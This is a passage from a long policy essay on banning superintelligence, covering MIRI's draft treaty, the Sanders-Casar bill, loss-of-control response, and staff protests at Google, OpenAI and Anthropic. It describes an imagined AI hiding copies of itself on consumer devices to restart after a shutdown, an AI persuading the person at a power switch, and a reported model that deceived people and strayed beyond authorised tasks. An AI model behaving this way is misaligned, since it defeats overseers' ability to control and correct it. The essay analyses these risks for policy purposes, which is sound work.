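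Yudkowsky underrates the value of delay. An extra year would give governments more time to negotiate the treaty he wants, and it would be worth more if the country that stopped was well ahead of the rest. He also moves from saying that control may fail to saying that everyone will die, though the case for a ban doesn't require that certainty. Suppose a ten-year ban reduced the chance of extinction by one percentage point. With about eight billion people alive, it would save 80 million lives on average. About 60 million people die each year. If the forbidden AI would have prevented 1% of those deaths, the ban would lead to 6 million more deaths over the decade, but if it would have prevented a quarter of them, the ban would lead to 150 million more. Someone who thinks the danger is small and the medical benefits are enormous can therefore accept all four premises and still oppose the ban,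 unless they also count the future generations who would never be born if humanity went extinct.

### Lawful force and private violence

Yudkowsky admits that calling for a law means calling for force. He argues that lawful force differs from other violence because people can predict and avoid it. Someone who pays their taxes knows that no tax collector will come with a gun. Lawful force comes from a short list of authorities whose rules ordinary people can learn. Yudkowsky accepts that such laws may still be very unjust. But people can at least stay safe by obeying them, which nobody can do when any stranger may decide to attack.

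Yudkowsky rejects private violence against AI companies and their staff as wrong and useless. He argues mainly that it is useless, since that should persuade even someone without moral scruples. The industry would replace anyone it lost and carry on, and the attack would turn the public against the cause. The record of nonviolent campaigns gives him some support. He wants Altman to face the same law as everyone else and to fear no violence beyond its enforcement.

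One commenter on the essay objected that states can be capricious too, and that Parliament fought Charles I because he had broken the country's own rules. This is a good reason to put limits on whoever enforces a ban, but it doesn't support private attacks, which have no published rules and no court of appeal.

The limits would matter a great deal, because Yudkowsky's ban could lead to war. In a 2023 essay for *Time*, he wrote that states should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by air strike. He still thinks so, if they try diplomacy first and use conventional weapons. If North Korea stole chips and built an unmonitored data centre, he would have the great powers warn it plainly and then carry out the threat. He argues that plain warnings prevent wars, and that Hitler in 1939 and Saddam Hussein in 1990 may have gone ahead partly because they misread softer ones. A clear threat is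 probably safer than a vague one. But North Korea has nuclear weapons, and Yudkowsky's confidence that it would not use them is a guess about a government outsiders understand poorly.

### MIRI's draft treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by MIRI researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt dangerous advances while letting people keep using current, safe AI. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) calls catastrophe the most likely result if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods.

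The draft bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and requires monitoring of runs above 10²². The ban would start at a hundredth of the size at which California's SB 53 begins to apply. The draft also bans research that would bring superintelligence closer or make cheating harder to detect, because a better training method would let developers do more with the same computing.

To enforce these limits, governments would have to know where the chips are. Owners would move every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about half a million dollars in 2025, into declared data centres. Governments would trace existing chips through sales records, electricity use, whistleblowers and their intelligence services, and would track new ones from the factory. Inspectors would then check what the chips in the declared centres were doing.

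The figure of 16 chips makes sense beside the limit on training. An H100 can do at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so a cluster just small enough to escape the rule would reach the limit in:

10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 10¹⁵ per second) ≈ 6 × 10⁷ seconds, or about two years

In practice, chips run at less than half of their maximum speed during training, so the work would take about five years. Someone cheating with a hundred such clusters could finish it in about three weeks if the clusters worked together efficiently, so inspectors would also have to detect anyone buying many small lots of chips.

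If a country breached the agreement, the other members would first demand information and inspections. If it persisted, they could impose trade restrictions and sanctions, sabotage its data centres and finally use military force. They could do the same to a country that had never joined.

Inspection would be the hardest part. Scher's (2025) talk on the proposal, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, acknowledges that harmless AI activity is difficult to distinguish from dangerous activity. Data centres use the same chips to answer customers' questions as to train new models. Inspectors would need access to the machines, and owners would fear for their trade secrets. If Anyone Builds It's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a version of the MIRI staff's text for readers of a book that Yudkowsky co-wrote, describes the treaty as an illustration, not a text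 ready to sign. It also says that its drafters are not experts in international law.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a national ban on superintelligence on 23 September 2026, after changing its central definition. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary from earlier that month, included AI that could "match or exceed" people across a broad range of tasks. Under the definition in their later press release, which appears in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, the AI must exceed human performance across most domains. The earlier wording could have covered a system that was only as good as a person at many things. Both versions also cover AI capable of disempowering humanity.

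The bill would also ban systems well short of superintelligence. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the bill defines a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as any that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six, including the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and the ability to get round restrictions and hack into computers. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of the six.

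A new Department of Artificial Intelligence would write safety rules, inspect advanced models and approve them before release. It could order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet or make it inoperable, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that developers would have to pause work on systems trained with more than 10²⁵ operations until the department was running.

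| | MIRI's draft treaty | Sanders and Casar's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | A coalition led by the US and China, with measures against outsiders | The US, which would seek agreements with other countries |
| Limit on computing | Ban above 10²⁴ operations, monitoring above 10²² | Pause above 10²⁵ operations |
| Other restrictions | Research towards superintelligence or against verification | Superintelligence and any system with a precursor trait |
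| Duration | Until development can proceed safely | Permanent for superintelligence, temporary for the pause |
| Response to a breach | Inspection, sanctions, sabotage, military force | Up to 20 years in prison, seizure of assets, closure of companies |
| Status on 5 December 2026 | A proposal that no government has adopted | In committee in both chambers |

By Yudkowsky's reasoning, the bill cannot be enough. When the sponsors of an earlier plan to stop new data centres in one country asked his opinion, he told them that a superintelligence could kill Americans just as easily from abroad. They then added a ban on exporting chips to countries without similar rules. Sanders and Casar's bill likewise makes export controls and international agreements part of American policy, but no American statute can bind China. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), Gary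 Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, objects to the ban because it is unilateral and permanent. He would accept an agency and perhaps a pause of several years.

Some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill, but it had little chance in the Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Democrats won both chambers in November. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends, and Sanders plans to revive it in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. Casar also wants a "skinny bill" limited to AI that builds better AI, and hopes that some Republicans will support it.

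President Trump could veto either bill, and Congress would need a two-thirds majority in each chamber to override him. The day before Sanders and Casar introduced theirs, Trump told the United Nations, "We will only encourage superintelligence." Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* notes that Trump seemed not to know the word's technical meaning, since he had just ordered officials to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

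### Failures left to ordinary law

A ban on one class of system can aim to remove only some of the risk from AI. Yudkowsky, who has libertarian leanings, would leave most of that risk alone. If a product endangers only customers who know what they are buying, he thinks the matter is normally between them and the company. If it may harm people nearby, as cigarette smoke does, he thinks cities and countries can try different laws. He wants treaties for products that can kill people on the other side of the world.

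Texas and the federal safety regulator would therefore still handle Waymo's failures around school buses. Courts and local legislators would deal with a chatbot's bad advice or a biased hiring program, and could do so by trial and error. MIRI's draft also leaves existing applications in use. A supporter of this kind of ban can favour steering for nearly everything AI does today.

Yudkowsky's test is less helpful for harms that cross borders but don't end civilisation. A criminal with an AI model can break into a hospital's computers from another continent. Judged by distance, this attack would be a matter for treaties. But the hospital can restore its systems and the software maker can fix the flaw, so states can handle most such attacks through ordinary criminal law and police cooperation. Whether people could recover from the failure is a better test than how far away its victims live.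 Sanders and Casar would ban more than either test would, because they would also ban systems because of hacking abilities that have so far caused recoverable harm.

### Would states keep to a treaty?

Critics doubt that international law can enforce the proposed ban. North Korea signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons anyway. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to give up the nuclear warheads on its territory in return for assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain, and Russia later invaded it twice. The Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons programme for years after joining the treaty that banned them. Critics fear that careful countries would obey a ban on superintelligence while ruthless ones kept working on it, so the worst governments would develop it first.

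They also think that AI is more tempting than nuclear weapons were. Both superpowers expected to lose a nuclear war, but a government may believe that whoever builds superintelligence first will win everything. Supporters of a ban answer that this belief is wrong, since nobody would control the winner's machine, and that leaders who understood this would fear their own project as much as their rival's. Yudkowsky points out that the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated against the spread of nuclear weapons despite hating each other. The reply is sound if leaders come to share his fear, but a president who promises to encourage superintelligence evidently does not share it.

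The nuclear record is better than the critics suggest. North Korea took about 21 years from joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty to its first test, and only nine countries have nuclear weapons, far fewer than many people expected in the 1950s. Those countries have had the bomb without destroying the world, but Yudkowsky believes that a single superintelligence could destroy it, so a similar record for superintelligence would be a disaster. A ban with a 2% chance of failing each year would have about a one-in-three chance of failing within 20 years. Its value would depend on what would happen without it. If somebody would almost certainly build a superintelligence in those years, the ban would still be a great improvement.

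Chips are also harder to police than uranium. They give off no radiation, and companies have already sold millions of them. Narayanan and Kapoor reject nonproliferation partly because training keeps getting cheaper. But very few factories can make the most advanced chips, and a data centre that uses as much electricity as a city is hard to hide. A treaty would work best against large projects in the next few years. It would become less reliable as methods improved, unless governments could also restrict research.

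### Can people learn gradually?

Many AI developers deny that there will be only one attempt at controlling a superintelligence. They expect to find faults in each generation of models and use improved methods on the next. According to TechRadar, OpenAI has described raising the limits on its models' intelligence step by step as its safety techniques improve. If this works, a superintelligence will be only slightly more capable than a system that people already know how to control, and a ban would stop the work through which they learn to control such systems.

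Yudkowsky answers that a model has a reason to behave only until it can overpower its developers. Earlier models lacked that power, so their good record is poor evidence of what the next one will do. Johnston's simulation gives each side some support. In it, control weakened gradually, which would leave time to respond, but developers saw only a fraction of the misbehaviour.

Developers could produce better evidence than either side has now. Before training each new model, they could publish a forecast of how well their existing safety methods would work on it, and outsiders could then compare the forecast with the results. Accurate forecasts over several generations would make gradual learning more credible. Repeated surprises would support Yudkowsky's view, and they would come while the failures were still recoverable. Even a perfect record would leave the last step untested, but it would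 still be some evidence.

The premise that lessons from weaker AI don't carry over to superintelligence is also a problem for the ban's supporters. The ban in MIRI's draft would last until development could proceed safely, and somebody would have to decide when that was. If the premise is true, even decades of research on weaker AI would not show that superintelligence is safe. Supporters would need another route, such as a theory of how models work that was good enough to replace trial and error. Yudkowsky has elsewhere suggested using the time to make people more intelligent. Without such a route, a temporary ban would in practice be permanent.

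### Drawing the line before the danger appears

Legislators cannot directly test whether a system is able to destroy humanity. A developer could also break a law against building superintelligence without knowing it, since a model's abilities become clear only after training. A useful ban therefore has to forbid something people can recognise before then.

Sanders and Casar chose precursor traits, and Reason objects that these describe AI already in use. The sponsors said in their press release that today's models can hack into computers and automate AI research. In November, the non-profit evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, mostly because the company used AI in its research. It is unclear whether a court would call that "greatly" accelerating research. The criminal penalties apply to reckless violations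 as well as intentional ones, so an executive could risk prison over how a court interprets "greatly".

The sponsors might reply that the bill is meant to stop today's most advanced systems. Casar said that it would immediately halt AI's capacity to develop new AI in place of people. Yudkowsky also wants the line drawn "sharply and conservatively", because nobody knows how much further development can go before it becomes impossible to stop. This is a fair defence of a line that falls too early, as a speed limit does for most drivers, but it does not justify a line that people cannot find, since Yudkowsky's own standard requires force to be predictable.

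Limits on computing meet that standard better. A company can calculate the size of a training run before it begins, and an inspector can check the calculation. But the amount of computing is a poor guide to danger. If researchers each year halved the computing needed for a given ability, a run of 10²⁴ operations would in ten years achieve what takes about 10²⁷ today. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit or stop researchers from finding better methods.

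Limits on computing and limits on dangerous traits would work best together. Legislators could reserve prison for people who knowingly exceed a computing limit or hide chips, and let a regulator order a company to stop when its model shows a dangerous trait. A company that disagreed could challenge the order in court while the model stayed switched off. This would still stop development early, without sending anyone to prison for misjudging what a model might become.

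### Who would control the enforcers?

A government that can decide who may train AI has a great deal of power. Bostrom's proposal for universal surveillance shows how far prevention could go. Toner objects to concentrating power even when the danger is real, and some opponents of Yudkowsky's proposed ban say it would require a worldwide tyranny.

He replies that people once said the same about nuclear weapons, yet governments slowed the spread of those weapons without making anyone obey the International Atomic Energy Agency in daily life. Most people will never want to spend billions of dollars on smuggled chips and a secret data centre, so forbidding it would barely affect them. Supporters can add that the present race also concentrates power, since a company that built a superintelligence and managed to control it might become stronger than any government.

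Yudkowsky's reply fits today's large projects better than the text of MIRI's draft. A cluster of 16 chips costs far less than billions of dollars, and many universities and medium-sized companies own larger ones. The ban on research would restrict what scientists may study and publish. As methods improved and the limit fell, the rules would apply to more people and become harder to distinguish from the surveillance that Toner fears.

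The American bill has a more immediate problem, because the president appoints the heads of cabinet departments and can dismiss them. If the Department of Artificial Intelligence existed now, its head would answer to a president who wants more superintelligence, and could approve a friendly company's models while shutting down that company's rivals. The bill's advisory board of experts could object but apparently not overrule the department. A narrow mandate would reduce the danger in both proposals, because an agency that could count chips and stop training runs, but not read users' messages or set prices, would be less useful to a tyrant. Independent courts could check that the agency treated companies alike.

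### Responding after control is lost

Any ban might fail, so governments also need to know what they would do next. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) considers cases in which AI operates outside anyone's control and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. Because no response plan can help when regaining control is impossible, Gruetzemacher wants governments to prepare in advance, so that they could regain control, even if at a cost, in cases where they now could not.

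The right response depends on whether the AI is working against people. In an accident, such as many trading programs reacting to one another too fast for anyone to intervene, automatic circuit-breakers could cut the connections between systems. Stock exchanges already halt trading automatically when prices collapse. An AI that resists control would adapt to a fixed response, so officials would take increasingly severe steps and keep each in place until they had confirmed the threat was over. They might begin by isolating one data centre, then shut down networks and whole regions of cloud computing, and as a last resort cut off electricity and industrial production.

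Containing the AI would not be enough, because it could restart. Gruetzemacher imagines an AI that has hidden pieces of itself on consumers' devices, with a small program that monitors the news. When the program finds reports that the emergency is ending, it restarts the AI, which now has information about how people responded the first time. Officials would have to remove the hidden pieces before restoring the networks, or replace much of the equipment.

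The most severe measures could themselves kill enormous numbers of people, because hospitals, water supplies and food deliveries need electricity. Leaders would therefore hesitate, perhaps for too long. Gruetzemacher argues that resilience would make them more willing to act. If a country had stores of food and medicine, spare power equipment and a plan for governing without networks, a shutdown would do less harm.

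Some invented figures show how much preparation could matter. Suppose a shutdown would certainly stop the AI but would kill 80 million people, while an AI left alone might kill all eight billion. The shutdown saves lives on average only if the chance of that catastrophe is above 80 million ÷ 8 billion, or 1%. If preparation cut the deaths from a shutdown to 800,000, the threshold would fall to 0.01%. No leader would black out a continent over a 0.01% risk, and frequent false alarms would make doing so a terrible policy. But preparation could let a leader who was waiting for near-certainty act somewhat sooner. Gruetzemacher asks for very high confidence before the most severe measures and admits that officials may not be able to get it quickly.

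Unlike Wildavsky, Gruetzemacher values this resilience partly because it would let governments take a drastic step in time to prevent an unrecoverable failure. He presents it as politically easier to achieve than a pause, and much of it would also help in a war or a severe solar storm.

Yudkowsky would probably answer that a superintelligence would not reveal itself until a shutdown could no longer stop it. Gruetzemacher replies that people don't have to outwit the machine if they rely on physical limits that no intelligence can get round, such as a power switch only a person can reach. That might work against a system that still needed human power stations, but less well against one that could persuade the person at the switch. Detection is the larger gap, and Gruetzemacher leaves it to others. The chip register in MIRI's draft would help here, since officials could use it to identify which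 data centres to disconnect, and governments could build one without agreeing on a ban.

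## Opposition to Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, 2018 to 2026

No legislature has banned superintelligence, and people who object to the way companies build or sell AI have mostly put pressure on the companies themselves, through petitions, resignations, leaks and lawsuits. Much of this is limited opposition, in which people try to change an institution's conduct without destroying it and accept restraints on their own methods. People who want to steer AI development need such opposition because a company that hears no objections will be slow to notice its mistakes, although a company can also understand an objection and not change what it does.

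Wichers writes in *Democracy Needs Friction To Function* that democracy "institutionalizes losing", because courts and minority protections let the losing side challenge a decision and perhaps reverse it later. Employees who lose an argument with their managers have no such recourse, so they can either keep complaining or leave.

### Exit and voice

The economist Albert Hirschman named these two responses exit and voice in a 1970 book. Exit means leaving, as when a customer changes supplier or an employee resigns. Voice means trying to change the organisation by complaining, organising or voting. *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (Hirschman, 1980), an article that revisits the book, argues that voice is especially valuable when producers don't know how to do better. Nursery staff can learn what went wrong from parents who complain, but they learn almost nothing when parents silently withdraw a child.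 If unhappy customers circulate among equally bad suppliers, each supplier gains as many as it loses and may never learn that anyone is unhappy. An AI researcher who leaves one developer over safety and quietly joins another may have just as little effect.

Speaking up takes time and courage, and everyone benefits from a better policy whether or not they campaigned for it, so most people wait for somebody else to act. Hirschman noticed that this can change when the public interest is at stake. People who dislike the taste of a food buy another brand, but they complain if it is a health hazard. Some also find taking part rewarding in itself. These motives may explain why well-paid engineers have risked their jobs over contracts that did them no personal harm.

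A threat to leave gives a complaint more force. But people who do leave can no longer argue from inside, and Hirschman warned in his book that those who care most may leave first.

### Experiments on dissent

Psychologists have tested whether disagreement improves a group's thinking and whether it has to be sincere. Charlan Nemeth of Berkeley describes two of the best-known experiments in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). In the earlier one, people sat behind partitions in groups of four and discussed by computer how much compensation an injured person should get. All favoured a low sum. The messages they saw from the others were scripted. In some groups, one scripted member argued for a high sum and appeared to believe it. In others, that member made the same arguments after the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. Afterwards, people who had faced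 the sincere dissenter listed more thoughts of their own and weighed both sides, while those who had faced the devil's advocate came up with more reasons for their original view.

*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose real opinion nobody knew, one known to disagree with the assigned position, and one known to believe it. All used the same script, but only the sincere dissenter led people to suggest more and better solutions to a management problem. Even the advocate known to believe the assigned position had no such effect. Nemeth suggests that people treat an assigned critic as an actor they cannot hope to persuade.

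More ideas don't guarantee a better decision, so *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006) used a task with a right answer. Groups of three students chose one of four applicants for a job as an airline pilot. Of ten attributes, the best applicant had seven good and three bad, while the others each had four good and six bad. But each student saw only six attributes per applicant, selected so that the best applicant looked worst, with three good and three bad against four good and two bad for the others. The students had to pool what they knew to find the right answer. They gave their preferences before being placed in groups that agreed or disagreed, so the disagreement was sincere.

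| Members before the discussion | Groups | Share that chose the best applicant |
|---|---|---|
| All preferred the same wrong applicant | 28 | 7% |
| Disagreed, and all were wrong | 46 | 26% |
| Disagreed, and one was right | 42 | 62% |
| All had the full information | 19 | 100% |

Groups that disagreed talked for about 26 minutes and mentioned 71% of the facts, compared with 15 minutes and 54% for groups that agreed. A dissenter who was right helped most. The benefit from dissenters who were wrong is less certain, because it depends on 12 successes in one set of groups against 2 in the other. A similar experiment in 1985 also found no benefit.

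That experiment had no devil's advocate. *Productive conflict in group decision making* (Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey, 2002) studied 201 employees and managers and found that sincere disagreement did more than an assigned devil's advocate to stop groups from looking only for information that supported their favourite option. *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey, 2008) found that groups were less inclined to persist with a losing course of action if they contained real disagreement and also used a devil's advocate. Although sincere dissent did better in the direct comparisons, an assigned critic may still be better than none.

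The results for teams in general are less encouraging. *The paradox of team conflict revisited* (Yuan, Yin and Sun, 2025) combined 268 samples and found a correlation of −0.09 between disagreement about the task and a team's performance. This link was very weak, and it varied so much between settings that disagreement probably helped some teams. Personal conflict had a stronger link with poor performance, at −0.28, and disagreement about the task looked more harmful where the two occurred together. Rice Business describes research that connects disputes over strategy among senior managers with worse decisions, because the two sides stop listening to each other. Poor performance can also cause quarrels, so these correlations do not prove that dissent harms performance.

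The students choosing a pilot also had a power that employees lack, because each group had to decide unanimously and so could not ignore a dissenter. All the students wanted to find the best applicant, whereas a company's managers may already know everything the objectors know and want something else.

AI companies employ assigned critics, called red teams, who attack a model and report how it fails. Nemeth's results are only a mild reason to doubt red teams, since anyone can check whether an attack worked, whatever the attacker believes. A critic's sincerity probably matters more when the company decides whether to release the model despite the failures found.

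### Google and Project Maven

In 2018, Google was helping the Pentagon with Project Maven, which used AI to analyse footage from military drones. About 4,000 employees signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the project and adopt a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would "ever build warfare technology" (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning software*, 2018). They warned that Maven would damage Google's brand and its ability to compete for talent. The warning about talent was credible because AI researchers were scarce and could easily find other jobs. About a dozen people resigned, the first known mass resignations at Google over a business decision (Gizmodo, 2018).

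On 1 June, executives told staff that Google would work on Maven until March 2019 but would not renew the contract, according to The Intercept (2018). A week later, the company published its AI principles. Castelino (2018), in *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons*, reports that Google pledged not to pursue technology likely to "cause or directly facilitate injury to people", but said it would keep working with armed forces in other ways.

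The employees had won most of what they asked for, but their protest changed Google's conduct far more than the Pentagon's. In October 2018 Google withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would comply with its principles. Maven continued with other contractors, including Palantir.

Google removed its promises on weapons and surveillance in February 2025, less than seven years after making them, as Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) reports. Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, co-wrote a post that cited global competition for leadership in AI.

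In April 2026, more than 600 employees, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, asked Pichai to refuse all classified military work. They argued that Google would have no way to see or stop harmful uses on secret networks, according to Financial Express' *'We call on you, Sundar'* (2026). Google signed a classified deal within hours, International Business Times UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* (2026) reports. The deal lets the Pentagon use Google's Gemini models for any lawful government purpose, and Google can't veto its decisions. The contract says the models should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human control. Experts cited in Nolan's *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (2026) say this wording does not bind the Pentagon.

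Nolan's account explains much of the difference from 2018. Layoffs, and the prospect that AI will replace engineers, have weakened the threat of resignation. After Maven, Google closed many of the internal mailing lists that staff had used to organise, and some employees in 2026 did not know that the letter existed. It eventually gathered about 1,000 signatures. Google's parent had about 85,000 employees in 2018 and more than twice as many in 2026, so the share who signed fell from about 5% to about 0.5%. OpenAI and xAI had already accepted similar terms, so a refusal by Google would also have harmed the Pentagon less.

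Two researchers who opposed the deal have since left. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner describes lobbying senior colleagues, proposing a framework that was never evaluated, and hearing from management that Google would not give in. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that Sofia Liguori, who had worked on making electricity grids more efficient, resigned in October over the company's military contracts. Neither departure ended the deal, but *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) credits Liguori with helping to force Google to reverse course on gagging former staff, a much smaller concession than ending the deal would have been.

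### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI had backed down on the same issue two years earlier. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed in Vox that the company asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it and not to disclose the promise. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left because he doubted that OpenAI would behave responsibly, refused to sign, though he believed he was giving up about 85% of his family's wealth.

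The critics wanted OpenAI to release former staff from these promises and let them keep their shares. They relied on publicity, which came at a bad time for OpenAI because the two leaders of its team on controlling superintelligence had just resigned. Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to people's shares. Vox then published company documents that contained the threat and had his signature on them. Within a week of the first article, OpenAI had told former employees that it would release nearly all of them from their promises and would not cancel their shares.

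The change appears to have lasted. It cost OpenAI little money, and once the company had released people in writing, it couldn't easily bind them again. The change also made further criticism possible. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, most of them from OpenAI, published a letter asking for a right to warn the public about risks. Ten months later, a dozen former OpenAI employees filed a court brief opposing the company's plan to restructure.

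### OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that advanced AI benefits everyone. In 2019 it created a commercial subsidiary with a cap on investors' profits. Anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit, which controlled the subsidiary. In December 2024 the company proposed to turn the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a business that must consider its stated mission as well as its shareholders. The nonprofit would have received shares in the new corporation but lost control of it.

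Former employees, academics, charities and competitors objected to OpenAI's restructuring plan. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now owned a competing AI company, sued. An open letter called *Not For Private Gain* asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to keep the nonprofit in charge. This gave the opponents leverage, because attorneys general enforce the law that a charity must use its assets for its purpose, and either one could have gone to court to stop the plan. Delay could also have cost OpenAI billions of dollars, because SoftBank, a Japanese investor, could cut its promised funding by that much if the restructuring was not finished by the end of 2025.

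On 5 May 2025, OpenAI announced that its nonprofit would keep control of the company. OpenAI's chairman said the board had decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to both attorneys general. Companies rarely acknowledge outside influence so plainly, so this is the best-documented case of opponents changing a major decision at an AI company.

Opponents of OpenAI's restructuring did not get everything they wanted. Under the final terms of October 2025, the nonprofit appoints the new corporation's directors and can dismiss them, but it owns only about 26% of the shares, and the cap on profits is gone. The nonprofit's safety committee can halt the release of a model, and the corporation's directors must consider only the mission when deciding questions of safety and security. But at the start, nearly the same people sat on both boards. A nonprofit board made up of the company's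 own directors is unlikely to overrule the company often, so the nonprofit's independence depends heavily on whom it appoints in future and whether the attorneys general keep watching.

### Pressure on Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, partly because they disagreed with OpenAI about safety. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training more capable models if its safety measures fell behind. It dropped this unilateral commitment in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that such promises made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. The company still publishes risk assessments of its models, but outsiders can no longer hold it to a promise to pause even if its competitors don't.

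OpenAI came under pressure at about the same time for agreeing to let the Pentagon use its models for any lawful purpose, after Anthropic had refused such terms. Nolan reports that employees objected, customers boycotted ChatGPT and at least one senior person resigned. Altman apologised for a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and said OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it. Customers could switch to a competitor in minutes, which probably gave the critics more leverage than Google's employees had a few weeks later.

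By the autumn, critics were objecting to how the companies develop AI as well as to their choice of customers. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Public attention to the risk surged, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026). David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, also resigned and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when it needs to, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026).

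On 8 October, in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged more employees to resign. Departures deprive a company of skilled workers and can alert the public. But if only the people who worry about safety leave, those who remain will run the tests and decide what counts as passing. Hirschman's warning applies strongly here, since outsiders cannot inspect an unreleased model. A resignation does most good when the person has information that the public needs and is free to publish it, or when managers have stopped listening. Someone who can still delay a dangerous release may do more good by staying.

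A statement organised by the Center for AI Safety on 18 November called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". It accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and its organisers also cited the abandoned pause commitment. The statement had some leverage because Anthropic was then preparing to sell shares to the public and depends on its reputation for caution. More than 1,000 people signed within a week. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) describes signers ranging from safety researchers to accelerationists, who want AI developed faster. This breadth attracts attention but weakens the demand, since hardly any change by Anthropic would satisfy both groups. As of early December, Anthropic does not appear to have restored the commitment.

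### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), published on 28 September, reports that OpenAI had cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, said that the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the model deceived people more and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

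Nothing OpenAI has said supports crediting critics with this decision, which came in the same month as Coxon's resignation. The company gave a failed test as the reason, and the tests would have produced the same results if nobody had resigned. Outside pressure could still have influenced how strictly OpenAI applied its standards, as could its embarrassment over the model that had broken into Hugging Face that summer. Crediting the critics would require evidence such as a standard that OpenAI tightened in response to them. The reports also do not say that the nonprofit's safety committee used its power to stop a release.

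The simplest explanation is that an internal check worked. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI says its stricter requirements are slowing releases. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in mid-November, so the delay lasted only weeks. Without the results for both models, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI fixed the fault or the new model only did better on the tests.

### Anthropic against the Pentagon

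Anthropic also opposed the US government in 2026. It already supplied the Pentagon, but it wanted assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon insisted on the right to use them for any lawful purpose. When Anthropic refused, the Pentagon labelled it a "supply chain risk". It also ordered the armed forces and all defence contractors to stop using Anthropic's products within six months, and Anthropic sued.

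Anthropic's opposition was strictly limited. It declined a contract, explained why in public and went to court, but did not disable software the military was already using. Its results in court have been mixed, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In August, a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. In September, a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's main designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

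There is a reasonable argument for the government's side. Voters elect the people who command the armed forces, but they don't elect Anthropic's leaders. A supplier that could veto lawful military decisions, or alter a system during a war, would have power without accountability. But the government could have met this concern by buying from someone else. The designation went further by also costing Anthropic business with every defence contractor.

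The punishment may have influenced other companies. Having just seen what happened to Anthropic, Google could argue in April that refusing the Pentagon's terms would create serious legal and business risks. OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon agreed to similar terms. Anthropic's refusal kept its models out of uses it objected to, but the Pentagon got what it wanted from other suppliers, as it had after Maven. A law limiting those uses would have bound all the suppliers.

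### Which changes lasted

Google's pledge was more than cosmetic, since it affected which contracts the company would seek. But it was not durable, because Google had made it on its own and could withdraw it the same way. Anthropic's commitment to pause, also voluntary, had the same weakness.

| Commitment | Who could undo it | Position on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
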